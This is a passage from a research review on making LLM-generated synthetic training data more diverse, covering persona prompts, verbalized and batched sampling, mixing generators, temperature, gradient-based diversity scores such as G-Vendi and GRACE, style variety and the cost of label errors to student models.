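Results on other tasks were mixed when Llama 3.1 70B did both jobs. BARE scored much higher on sorting newsgroup posts (49% against 30%) but lower on detecting spam (an F1 of 0.771 against 0.848).

With only three seed examples, BARE produced much better student models than the instruction-tuned model did. Zhu and colleagues then enlarged the seed set and drew three examples at random for each prompt, and by about 100 seeds the two methods produced similar students. A base model can therefore add variety from outside the tuned generator, but a modest collection of real examples can replace it.

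### How much detail a persona needs

Persona prompting rests on the idea that a specific description leads to specific text. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether this detail matters. They took 100 creative-writing requests and 100 personas from Persona Hub, and shortened each persona to its first clause. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 then answered the requests with the full persona, the short one or none.

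Longer texts tend to contain more repetition, which can distort this comparison, so in half of the conditions the prompt also limited the answer to roughly the length of the human one. The table shows compression ratios, which measure how far a program can shrink the text by exploiting repetition. A lower ratio means more varied text, and the human answers scored 2.51.

| | Llama | Llama, length limit | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, length limit |
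|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Full persona | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.20 |

The extra detail made no difference for Llama and very little for DeepSeek. For Llama, the length limit reduced repetition about three times as much as a persona did. Neither kind of persona improved diversity on an embedding-based measure.

This seems to conflict with *PiKa*, where almost every instruction had a near-copy once the personas were removed. But in *PiKa* the persona determined which task the generator invented, while Kambhatla and colleagues fixed 100 different requests in advance, so the persona could only change how each was answered. They also found that longer requests led to more similar answers from the full and short personas. Personas probably help when they determine the subject, and a job title may often be enough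 for that.

### Asking for many samples at once

A model that writes one sample per call has no access to its earlier samples. Singh and colleagues found that requesting many samples in one response gave much more variety, but they did not isolate the effect on a student model. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) isolated that effect in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*. They had GPT-4.1 nano write 500 software requirements per label, either one or twenty at a time. Both versions varied attributes such as the industry and the format, so the experiment measures what batching adds to attribute-based prompting. They then trained BERT on the data for four classification tasks.

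| Task | F1, one per prompt | F1, twenty per prompt | F1, real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| Quality or not | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.688 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.845 |
| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.372 |

Average similarity fell by 22–28% and every student improved, but the size of the gains calls for some caution. A classifier that always answered "not security" would score about 0.49 on the first task, and the student that gained 44 points started below that. On the functional task, the student still did worse than a constant guess even with the batched data.

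El-Hajjami and Salinesi also let the generator revise its own prompt to make the samples' embeddings less similar. The student's F1 rose by 32.5 points on the functional task and fell by 7.8 on the defect task, but average similarity barely changed on either. The revised prompts evidently changed something other than semantic diversity, perhaps how clearly the samples fitted their labels.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a list of responses and a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so asking for a joke yields one particular joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes yields a spread that resembles the pretraining text. On poems, Tülu 3's diversity after preference training was 10.8% with a direct prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling, which is about two thirds of the base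 model's 45.4%.

They also tested the method on training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths problems per prompt type, a third model solved them, and three small students trained on the results. Averaged over the students and three maths tests, accuracy was:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.8% |
| One problem per call | 30.6% |
| Five problems per call | 34.3% |
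| Five per call, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on the problems written one at a time made the student models worse. Asking for a list accounts for 3.7 points of the recovery, and asking for probabilities accounts for another 1.8, though the second effect may not be reliable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from having the earlier samples in the model's context, which any list provides.

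### Repetition across separate calls

A single response can hold only so many samples, so a large dataset needs hundreds of calls. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5 mini write five ideas per call for 200 calls, with no memory between calls. They counted an idea from the last 50 calls as a repeat if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of an idea from the first 50. The repetition rate was 34% for exam questions, 8.4% for writing prompts and 4% for packaging concepts.

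Dynamic Context Evolution adds three things to the loop:

1. The model estimates how likely another model would be to have the same idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 10% or more.
2. The program stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects a new one whose similarity to any of them is above 0.85.
3. Each new prompt lists recent ideas and crowded topics to avoid. It also rotates through four instructions, such as to fill neglected categories or to imagine a designer from another industry.

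Repetition fell to zero in all three domains, at a cost of about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas. But this result follows from the design, because the filter and the repetition measure use the same embeddings and the same cut-off. Rejecting near-duplicates without the other two parts also reduced repetition to zero.

The evidence for the changing prompts is better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the generator, the filter rejected 30.1% of ideas under a fixed prompt and 11.0% under changing ones, so the new prompts made the model repeat itself less. They also gave a steadier number of distinct clusters of packaging ideas, with 17 or 18 in each of three runs, against 2, 14 and 17 without the method. But when Lingo and Chhajer allowed smaller clusters, the plain prompts produced more clusters. The model's estimates of how predictable its ideas were proved nearly useless for ranking them, with a correlation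 of only −0.065 between an idea's rating and its distance from the centre of the set. This is another reason to doubt that stated probabilities contribute much to the effect of verbalized sampling.

It is unclear whether the extra variety helps a student model. The classifiers trained on the ideas predicted category labels that the generator had invented, and they were tested on items from the same generated sets. With the number of categories held equal, F1 was slightly higher than with plain prompts for packaging (19.3% against 17.1%) and writing (14.2% against 13.2%). For exam questions it fell from 83.8% to 12.7%, largely because only 54 training examples remained.

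### Mixing several generators

Another way to get variety from outside a tuned model is to add other tuned models. If $K$ generators each write an equal share of a large dataset, its average similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\, s_{\text{within}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) s_{\text{between}}$$

where $s_{\text{within}}$ is the average similarity of two texts by the same generator and $s_{\text{between}}$ that of two texts by different ones. Two generators achieve half of the possible reduction and five achieve 80%, so the gains shrink quickly. They also depend entirely on how different the generators are.

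Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, tested this with comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos, using 35 models from nine providers and up to about 15 models per video. They compared one model with several, each prompted with and without attributes typical of a community, such as technical comparisons or brief reactions. Attributes added more variety in meaning and wording than extra models did, and one model with attributes came close to many models with attributes. Extra models helped more with variety in tone, such as humour, sarcasm and emotion. Human comments were the most varied on every measure. The attributes came from clusters of the real comments, so those prompts included outside information. However, the gap to human comments was similar on newer videos, for which a model had proposed the attributes.

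None of this had much effect on the student model. A BERT emotion classifier had an F1 of 0.63 when trained on comments from one model, 0.62 with comments from several models, and 0.64 with attribute-based prompting, whether the comments came from one model or several. Human training data also gave 0.64.

Parikh's census suggests why mixing models often adds little variety. Most models give the same answer, and those that don't tend to agree on the second choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Answers from the major labs' models were at least as concentrated as those from the full panel, so a mixture of well-known assistants writing about trees would still mostly write about oaks. The most unusual answers came from lightly trained models and models tuned for role-play. In 32% of its responses, Phi-4, the most unusual model, gave an answer that no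 other model gave, but only 15 of a sample of 22 such answers were valid.

### What temperature changes

Temperature $T$ rescales the scores $z_i$ that a model gives to the possible next words (strictly, tokens):

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A higher temperature $T$ evens out the probabilities. If a model names "oak" 95% of the time and "maple" 5%, raising $T$ from 1 to 1.4 lowers "oak" only to 89%. In the formula for preference training, a temperature equal to $\gamma$ would restore the base model's spread over equally good one-word answers, but it would also weaken the term that favours good answers over bad ones. In a longer text, temperature acts on every word separately, including words where only one choice makes sense.

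Raising the temperature mostly varies how a model phrases an idea it was already likely to have. Zhu and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.5 to 1.0. For coding problems, average similarity fell from 0.450 to 0.365, but the share of samples that passed as real also fell, from 53% to 33%, and the student model's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.1%. For questions about medical abstracts, similarity stayed between 0.375 and 0.377. Tripto and colleagues found no significant gain from varying a single model's sampling settings, and Yun and colleagues report that collapse persists at high temperatures. A higher temperature can still help when combined with a better prompt, as Zhang and colleagues found for verbalized sampling. Users cannot set the temperature of some newer models, including GPT-5 mini.

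### An experiment that could decide the matter

The evidence so far suggests that prompting can undo much of the collapse in variety, but perhaps not all of it. Tuned models can list far more when asked than they write by default. However, *PRISM* (2026) points out that some of the loss can lie in the trained weights, and in the YouTube study by Tripto and colleagues, human comments stayed more varied than the generated ones under every kind of prompt. Nobody has properly measured how much variety a base model adds once the prompts for the tuned model are as good as current methods allow.

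A decisive test would give the base and tuned versions of one model the same total budget, including editing. The tuned version would use its strongest prompts, with randomly drawn attributes, many samples per response and a record of earlier samples. The same editor would correct both sets of drafts. Researchers would then audit the results and select sets of equal size with the same share of valid samples. They would train several student models on each set, repeat the runs, and test on real data from more than one source. They should run the comparison with 3, 30 and 300 seed examples, because the base model's advantage has so far appeared only when seeds were scarce. Zhu and colleagues came closest by using the same editor for both kinds of draft, but their tuned model used only a plain prompt, and the edited sets differed in how often their samples passed as real. If the base model's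 drafts still produced better students, the tuned model would lack something that prompting cannot restore. If the gap closed, improving the prompt would be the simpler option.

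## Which kinds of diversity make a better student

A student model can learn very different amounts from two datasets that look equally diverse, for example because one varies the wording of its problems and the other varies the problems themselves. Researchers have studied which kinds of diversity help by scoring many datasets and checking which scores predict the student's results, and by changing one property of the data and comparing the students trained on each version.

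### Banned words, hints and chaining

Researchers who paid people to write paraphrases had several ways of steering them away from the obvious ones. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, tried three of these incentives on language models. All of them use paraphrases from a first round with a plain prompt:

- With taboo words, the second prompt bans the three words that best identify the label in the first round. For baggage questions, these might be "bag", "suitcase" and "luggage".
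- With hints, the prompt shows the generator a few unusual paraphrases of the same seed as examples. "Unusual" means that their embeddings lie far from the label's average.
- With chaining, the unusual paraphrases become the seeds of the second round.

Five generators from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, paraphrased sentences from six datasets of news, reviews and requests to assistants. This gave 30 combinations of generator and dataset, each with six seeds per label. The students were BERT and Mistral 7B.

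Banning words increased the vocabulary in all 30 combinations, by about 2% to 10%, and such a consistent rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Cegin and colleagues report that the increases were not statistically significant, but their test may have been too weak to detect them. They collected each dataset five times, and a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five pairs of values cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. If they tested each combination separately, no increase could have been significant at their threshold of 0.05.

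The larger vocabulary did not reliably help the students. Compared with plain paraphrases, taboo words made BERT significantly better in one combination and worse in three, and made Mistral better in nine and worse in two. One likely problem is that the program chose the taboo words for the whole label, so they often had nothing to do with the sentence being paraphrased.

Hints increased the vocabulary in only nine of the 30 combinations, yet they produced the best classifiers. Mistral's average accuracy rose in 25 combinations, significantly in 14, and its results varied less from run to run. BERT's gains were smaller and rarely significant. The choice of hints seems to matter, because unusual paraphrases as hints led to higher average accuracy than randomly chosen ones in 29 combinations for BERT and 27 for Mistral. Chaining made no consistent difference, and combining hints with taboo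 words worked worse than using one alone.

A manual check of half the paraphrases found no wrong labels, so they do not explain these results. Cegin and colleagues measured only lexical diversity, so the hints may have added variety in meaning that was not measured, or may have shown the generator what a good paraphrase looks like.

### Which scores predict the student's results

A larger comparison also found that lexical diversity poorly predicts student performance. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built 53 training sets of 10,000 conversations each, using selection methods that favour different kinds of variety. They trained Llama 3 8B on every set and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets, then compared the diversity scores with the students' results on two chat benchmarks.

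| Diversity measure | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Evenness over clusters of topics | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum is their own measure. It adds up how new each sample is compared with the others:

$$\text{NovelSum} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j}\; d_{ij}$$

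Here $d_{ij}$ is the embedding distance between samples $i$ and $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$, with 1 for the nearest. Close neighbours therefore count most, and a near-copy lowers the score. The factor $\sigma_j$ is larger where the source data is crowded. Yang and colleagues include it because maths and code samples can have similar embeddings but teach different things.

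The 0.97 correlation is probably too high. Changing the exponent on $\sigma_j$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers it to 0.76, so the settings may be fitted to these Llama results, and the Qwen figure is a safer estimate. The comparison also includes sets with only 100 distinct samples and sets from older collections such as Alpaca, whose answers are weaker, so some of the correlation may reflect quality. Using NovelSum to select data provides better evidence. Llama trained on 10,000 samples selected for high NovelSum scored 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5 for a random selection and 75.9 for the best earlier method.

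On other tasks, diversity is less consistently linked to a better student. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares 112 ways of generating training data for detectors of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery. A lexical diversity score, combined with scores for coherence and for how clearly the text showed the behaviour, helped somewhat to predict which data would work, but no correlation exceeded 0.49. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model solved the same maths questions using up to 64 strategies. Each increase in the number of strategies raised the Vendi score of the embeddings but did not always improve the student.

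### Comparing samples by what they teach

An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so the same arithmetic problem in a new setting looks like a different sample. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares samples by the change each would make to a model, using a measure called G-Vendi.

During training, a model computes a gradient for each sample. This is a list with one number per weight, and it shows how to adjust the weights to make the sample's answer more likely. Let $\ell(z)$ be the model's loss (its error) on a sample $z$. After one small training step on $z$, with step size $\eta$, the loss on another sample $z'$ falls by about

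$$\eta \;\nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on one sample has much the same effect as training on the other, whereas if they are at right angles, training on one barely affects the other. A dataset with gradients in many directions should therefore help with many possible test questions, even if nobody knows them in advance. *Spokes* (2026), which applies G-Vendi to selecting pretraining data, adds that updates in different directions interfere less with one another.

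The calculation has four steps:

1. A small, ready-made proxy model (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) processes each sample, and the program computes the gradient for the sample's answer.
2. The program scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Each gradient has about half a billion entries. Multiplying it by a random matrix $\Pi$ of +1s and −1s reduces it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the angles between gradients, up to a common scale.
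4. The program computes the Vendi score of the shortened gradients.

With $g_i$ as the scaled gradient of sample $i$ and $n$ samples in total, the table of similarities is

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\,(\Pi^\top g_i)\cdot(\Pi^\top g_j)$$

and G-Vendi follows from the eigenvalues of $K$, scaled to add up to 1, in the same way as the ordinary Vendi score. The result is roughly the number of different directions in which the dataset would push the model. It is also fairly cheap for large datasets, because a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full table of sample pairs.

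### Evidence from more than 300 training runs

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write 1.5 million maths problems and 1.5 million sentence pairs. For each pair, the student must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first. They drew 300 training sets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples from these pools. All samples for a task came from the same pipeline, so their quality should be similar. To get a wide range of diversity, they deliberately made some of the sets varied or repetitive, as judged by either gradients or embeddings.

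The students were Llama 3.2 1B for maths and DeBERTa, a small classifier, for sentence pairs. For each task, Jung and colleagues measured the student's average result on seven out-of-distribution tests, as a percentage of what the same model achieved after training on the whole pool. The table gives rank correlations between student results and each diversity measure. The last column uses results on GSM8K and MATH, whose training problems had served as seeds.

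| Diversity measure | Maths, out-of-distribution | Sentence pairs, out-of-distribution | Maths, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Variety of skills needed, listed by a large model | 0.81 | – | 0.70 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

G-Vendi was the best predictor in every column, even though the embedding model was 14 times the size of the proxy. Its advantage over embeddings was large for maths but small for sentence pairs. With a different instruction-tuned proxy, the correlation for maths was nearly the same (0.91), but with a base model as the proxy it was lower (0.77).

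On the out-of-distribution tests, a varied set of 10,000 samples often beat a repetitive set of 100,000. On GSM8K and MATH, set size mattered more. Very low diversity still lowered scores, but with 100,000 samples, raising G-Vendi above about 40 did not reliably improve them.

### Many seeds or many personas

In the same study, Jung and colleagues tested directly whether variety in subject matter can replace variety in the problems. They generated two sets of 100,000 maths problems with prompts that contained both example problems and a persona. One set used many seeds and few personas, and the other did the reverse. They then trained students on samples of various sizes from each set, with five runs per size.

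| | 10,000 seeds, 100 personas | 100 seeds, 10,000 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Student's relative score, 10,000 samples | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Student's relative score, 50,000 samples | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 samples | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi score on embeddings, 10,000 samples | 22.0 | 24.5 |

The set with many seeds produced a much better student at both sizes and had a higher G-Vendi score. The set with many personas had a higher Vendi score on embeddings. That set had only 100 seeds, so the generator presumably placed the same few kinds of problem in thousands of settings, such as a cellist's tour or an astronaut's rations. The new settings made the embeddings more varied without giving the student the new kinds of solution it needed.

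This is a serious problem for anyone who uses personas to generate maths problems and then checks the result with embeddings. It suggests that a new persona is a poor replacement for a new seed when the student has to learn reasoning. It does not mean that personas do harm, because Jung and colleagues did not combine many seeds with many personas.

### Generating the samples that are missing

Prismatic Synthesis uses the gradients during generation, to decide which new samples to keep. It starts from a seed dataset and repeats three steps:

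1. The program groups the existing samples into clusters with similar gradients. The number of clusters is 1% of the number of samples.
2. The generator writes new samples after reading five examples from the pool.
3. The program assigns each new sample to a cluster and keeps it only if that cluster is among the smaller half.

The loop resembles Self-Instruct but filters by gradients instead of word overlap. A reworded copy of a common problem would normally fall into a large cluster and be discarded, but the filter would keep an unusual problem even if its wording was ordinary.

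Jung and colleagues compared Prismatic Synthesis with plain prompting from examples and with personas, using up to 100,000 maths problems. Personas gave the best results below about 5,000 samples, but their results then levelled off and were no better than plain prompting by 100,000. Prismatic Synthesis was still improving at that point, which is good evidence that its gradient filter adds something the other methods lack.

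They then built a set of a million problems. A 32-billion-parameter model solved each problem up to three times, and the program kept the problem if at least two answers agreed. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on this set averaged 75.3% on seven maths tests. DeepSeek's own model of that size, trained on solutions from a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8%. For sentence pairs, training on 515,000 generated samples gave an average of 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for training on a mixture of three established datasets with 943,000 samples. These comparisons are weaker evidence about diversity, because the datasets also differ in size, source and filtering.

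### When gradient diversity misleads

A high G-Vendi score is meaningful only when data quality is controlled, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how poorly the score can predict student accuracy otherwise. The researchers had 15 generators solve the same GSM8K problems at several temperatures and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on each set of solutions. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and the student's accuracy was only 0.44. Choosing the generator with the highest G-Vendi would have produced a student 14.5 points less accurate than the best choice would have.

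Solutions written by the untrained student itself had the highest G-Vendi score, but a student trained on them reached an accuracy of 4%. Near-random text pushes a model in every direction, so it scores as extremely diverse. G-Vendi also kept rising with temperature, while the student's results first improved and then declined.

Their alternative, GRACE, also takes the size of the student's gradients into account. Small gradients mean that the student needs little adjustment to fit the text. Gradients are large for near-random text, and largest of all for the untrained student's own solutions. They can also be large for correct solutions that do not suit the student. The program splits the problems into $C$ parts and computes

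$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Tr}\big(\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes the size and direction of the gradients in part $i$, and $\hat{\Sigma}_{-i}$ describes how the directions are spread in all the other parts. The inverse gives a large gradient more weight if its direction is rare in the other parts. A dataset gets a lower score, which is better, if its gradients are small and well spread. GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's accuracy, and the generator it picked was within 0.3 points of the best.

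The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Jung and colleagues varied the problems while using the same generator, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues varied the model that solved a fixed set of problems. G-Vendi seems useful for choosing among samples from one pipeline but unreliable for choosing between pipelines.

### Writing style against topic

Variety in writing style can be the most useful kind for training a classifier. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) generated conversations between users, such as travellers, and an automated assistant, without using human-written examples. The student had to recognise what the user wanted at each turn. Some prompts included randomly chosen topic attributes, such as the destination or the number of travellers. Others included style attributes,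 such as polite full questions, bare keywords, slang or an aggressive tone.

They tested two students, Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller DistilRoBERTa, on private data from a real trip-planning assistant and on a public dataset. Each version of the training data had 1,000 conversations. The table gives accuracy on human-written test data.

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, private | Llama, public | DistilRoBERTa, private | DistilRoBERTa, public |
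|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Varied style helped both students on both datasets, while varied topics helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa worse. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues point out that the topic attributes mainly added names and numbers, which don't change what the user wants. Style also mattered more on the private data, where real customers from many countries write less uniformly than the people who produced the public dataset.

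They attribute the result to spurious correlations, which are features that happen to accompany a label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning. In one experiment, they kept generated data for two labels and replaced the data for every other label with human-written text. The average F1 for those two labels fell from 0.84 to 0.38. The student had apparently learned that text in a language model's style belonged to one of the two labels.

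The experiment is strong evidence against mixing human and generated data unevenly across labels. It explains the table less convincingly, because every label there had generated data, and a style shared by all labels cannot show which label an example belongs to. A simpler explanation is that real users write in many styles, and a student trained on one performs badly on the others. Figures for the mixed experiment with varied styles would help to decide between these explanations, but Abbasiantaeb and colleagues give none.

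Adding style after generation was less reliable than including style attributes in the original prompt. Models trained to rewrite finished conversations in a more human style led to lower accuracy in most comparisons, and one of them changed what the user wanted in 7.4% of cases.

### Variety in difficulty

Samples can also differ in how hard they are to learn, which neither embeddings nor word counts capture. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measured this by following each sample through the student's training. If $p_t$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct label at step $t$ of $T$, then

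$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - \text{confidence})^2}$$

Correctness is the share of steps at which the student predicts the correct label. Easy samples have high confidence and low variability, hard samples are low on both, and ambiguous samples have high variability.

Lago and colleagues generated data with six open models for tasks such as rating film reviews, labelling emotions and analysing grammar. They tried a basic prompt, one with two human-written examples, one with examples of different difficulty, and one that asked for ambiguous samples. None of these prompts consistently changed the mix of difficulty. For emotions, even the largest generator failed to produce the hard samples found in human data.

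They also trained students on only a third of each dataset. The results below are for five-level ratings of film reviews and for an out-of-distribution test on Yelp reviews.

| Training samples | Written by Gemma 3 12B: films | Yelp | Written by people: films | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.3% | 44.1% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Random third | 38.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Third with highest correctness | 42.4% | 47.6% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
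| Third with highest confidence | 19.9% | 23.0% | 56.5% | 57.3% |

Selecting by correctness beat a random third for three of the four generators tested on this task. Selecting the highest-confidence samples worked well for human data but very badly for Gemma's. The highest-confidence human samples evidently still cover the task, while the generated ones may be near-copies or mostly share one label. Some of these failures could also come from unstable training, because a student trained on a random third of another model's data scored exactly 20% on Yelp, the score it would get by giving every review the same rating if the five ratings were equally common.

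### Matching the variety to the test

A measure that looks only at the training data cannot tell whether its variety will be useful. The fidelity-diversity metrics of Wang and colleagues, whose diversity score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on GSM8K, use a reference set to represent what the data should cover. For generated and reference sets of equal size, the scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-d_{\text{near}}/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(d_{\text{match}} - d_{\text{near}})/\kappa}$$

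Here $d_{\text{near}}$ is the average distance from a generated sample to the nearest reference sample. $d_{\text{match}}$ is the smallest average distance possible when each generated sample is paired with a different reference sample. Finding that pairing is an optimal transport problem. The constant $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random reference samples.

Suppose the airline's reference set has two questions about flights and two about baggage, and the generator writes four about flights. Let questions on the same subject be 0.1 apart and questions on different subjects 1 apart. Every generated question has a reference question 0.1 away, so $d_{\text{near}}$ is 0.1. But two of them must be paired with baggage questions, which raises $d_{\text{match}}$ to 0.55. With $\kappa$ at 0.525, fidelity is 0.83 and diversity only 0.42. Four generated questions about four different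 animals would vary more among themselves, but they would cover neither subject in the reference set.

The reference set also helps explain why embeddings worked here and failed in the persona experiment. Wang and colleagues' training sets differed mainly in how many original problems they came from, so almost any difference in the embeddings reflected new problems. Personas added differences that did not raise scores on the maths tests.

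The other results fit the same pattern. A maths test from a new source requires new kinds of solution, so varying the problems helps, while varying their settings does little. The trip-planning assistant handles a fixed list of requests, but its users write in many styles, so varying the style helps. Varied subtopics help when the label is a broad subject, as in the New York Times experiment with AttrPrompt, because real articles on a subject such as "economy" also vary in subtopic. When the test closely resembles the training data, it contains less that is new, so more or better samples can matter more than wider variety, in line with the survey by Havrilla and colleagues.

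This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it would be stronger if someone had predicted them. No study here varied style, subject and reasoning separately in one dataset and then tested the student on material that required each. The explanation is still a sensible basis for deciding what to vary first. A designer with some real inputs can look at how they differ from one another, vary those properties, and check the coverage with a reference-based score. G-Vendi makes more sense when no such inputs exist and the task involves reasoning, because it was designed for situations where any kind of test question might come up.

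## How much error variety is worth

A generator makes the fewest mistakes when it writes what it would usually write. Asked for a question about flights, it might produce "Which flights go to Denver tomorrow?", which clearly fits its label. If the prompt also specifies a worried traveller who types only keywords, it might produce "Nairobi tonight, two bags??", which could equally be a baggage question. Most ways of adding variety push the generator away from its usual output, so they also tend to add wrong labels, dropped details and invented ones. Some error is tolerable, since barely half of the original Self-Instruct samples were fully correct and they still improved the student. The tolerable amount depends on the kind of error and on what the student has to learn.

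### Wrong labels hide part of the benefit

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) made an early measurement of this trade-off in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*. They had GPT-3 write at least 5,600 short texts for each of eight classification tasks, and tried two ways of making the texts more diverse. One was to raise the temperature from 0.3 to as high as 1.3. The other was logit suppression, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared often in the dataset. Both methods increased diversity but also made more of the labels wrong, and suppression caused more of these errors. The BERT classifiers trained on the texts still improved, and their accuracy was 9.4 points higher with both methods together than with neither.

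Chung and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels without changing the texts. The gain from the two methods rose to 17.8 points, so label errors had offset almost half of the benefit of variety. These figures are upper limits, because the corrections for most tasks came from a classifier trained on real data, and anyone who had that data would not need to generate more. Correcting only 180 texts also helped. Simple classifiers extended those corrections to the rest, and the students trained on the most varied data then classified the test texts better than GPT-3 did from a few examples.

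Removing texts that fitted none of the labels gave no consistent gain. Chung and colleagues suggest that this filter may also have discarded useful texts near the boundary between two labels.

Raising the temperature seems a poor way to increase variety, even with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text, and that less of its output then resembled real text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) finds that raising the temperature often does little to widen the range of a model's output, while lowering it makes the output more precise. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) provides a small counterexample, in which a hand check found 59% of labels correct at a temperature of 0.8 and 48% at 0.2.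 With 100 samples at each setting, this difference could easily be chance.

### Car searches that lose a constraint

Attributes in the prompt cause more specific errors, which Ventirozos and colleagues examined in their study of car searches. The generator wrote each query from a search intent, a list of settings such as make, maximum price and sort order, drawn from a form with 47 fields. The student, a parser, learned to recover the settings from the query. Because the settings were chosen before the query was written, they served as the right answer, and a sample was faulty if its query didn't express them.

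The six generators wrote queries from nine families of prompts. The plain prompt contained only the intent and a general instruction. Seven other families added one or more of three extra instructions: a personality, which might make the wording more polite or hesitant; vague adjectives, such as "reliable"; and a syntax, such as a bare noun phrase or a few keywords. The ninth family described a shopper from a particular British postcode area. Ventirozos and colleagues trained a separate parser on 10,910 queries from each family and tested it on the human-annotated queries. A setting counted as correct only if both the field and the value matched.

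| Added to the prompt | Parser F1 | Generated queries that every parser missed | Of these, judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.98 | 73 | 23 (32%) |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 127 | 48 (38%) |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 72 | 24 (33%) |
| Personality | 77.99 | 85 | 24 (28%) |
| Adjectives and syntax | 78.55 | 116 | 46 (40%) |
| Personality and syntax | 79.05 | 120 | 50 (42%) |
| Demographics | 79.19 | 129 | 48 (37%) |
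| Personality and adjectives | 79.40 | 82 | 30 (37%) |
| All except demographics | 79.62 | 123 | 52 (42%) |

Every addition improved the parser, but syntax added less than a point on its own, even though its wording was varied. Averaged over all combinations, personality added 1.7 points, adjectives 1.3 and syntax 0.8. The gains overlapped, and the best parser was not statistically distinguishable from the one for personality and adjectives or from one trained on a mixture of all nine families.

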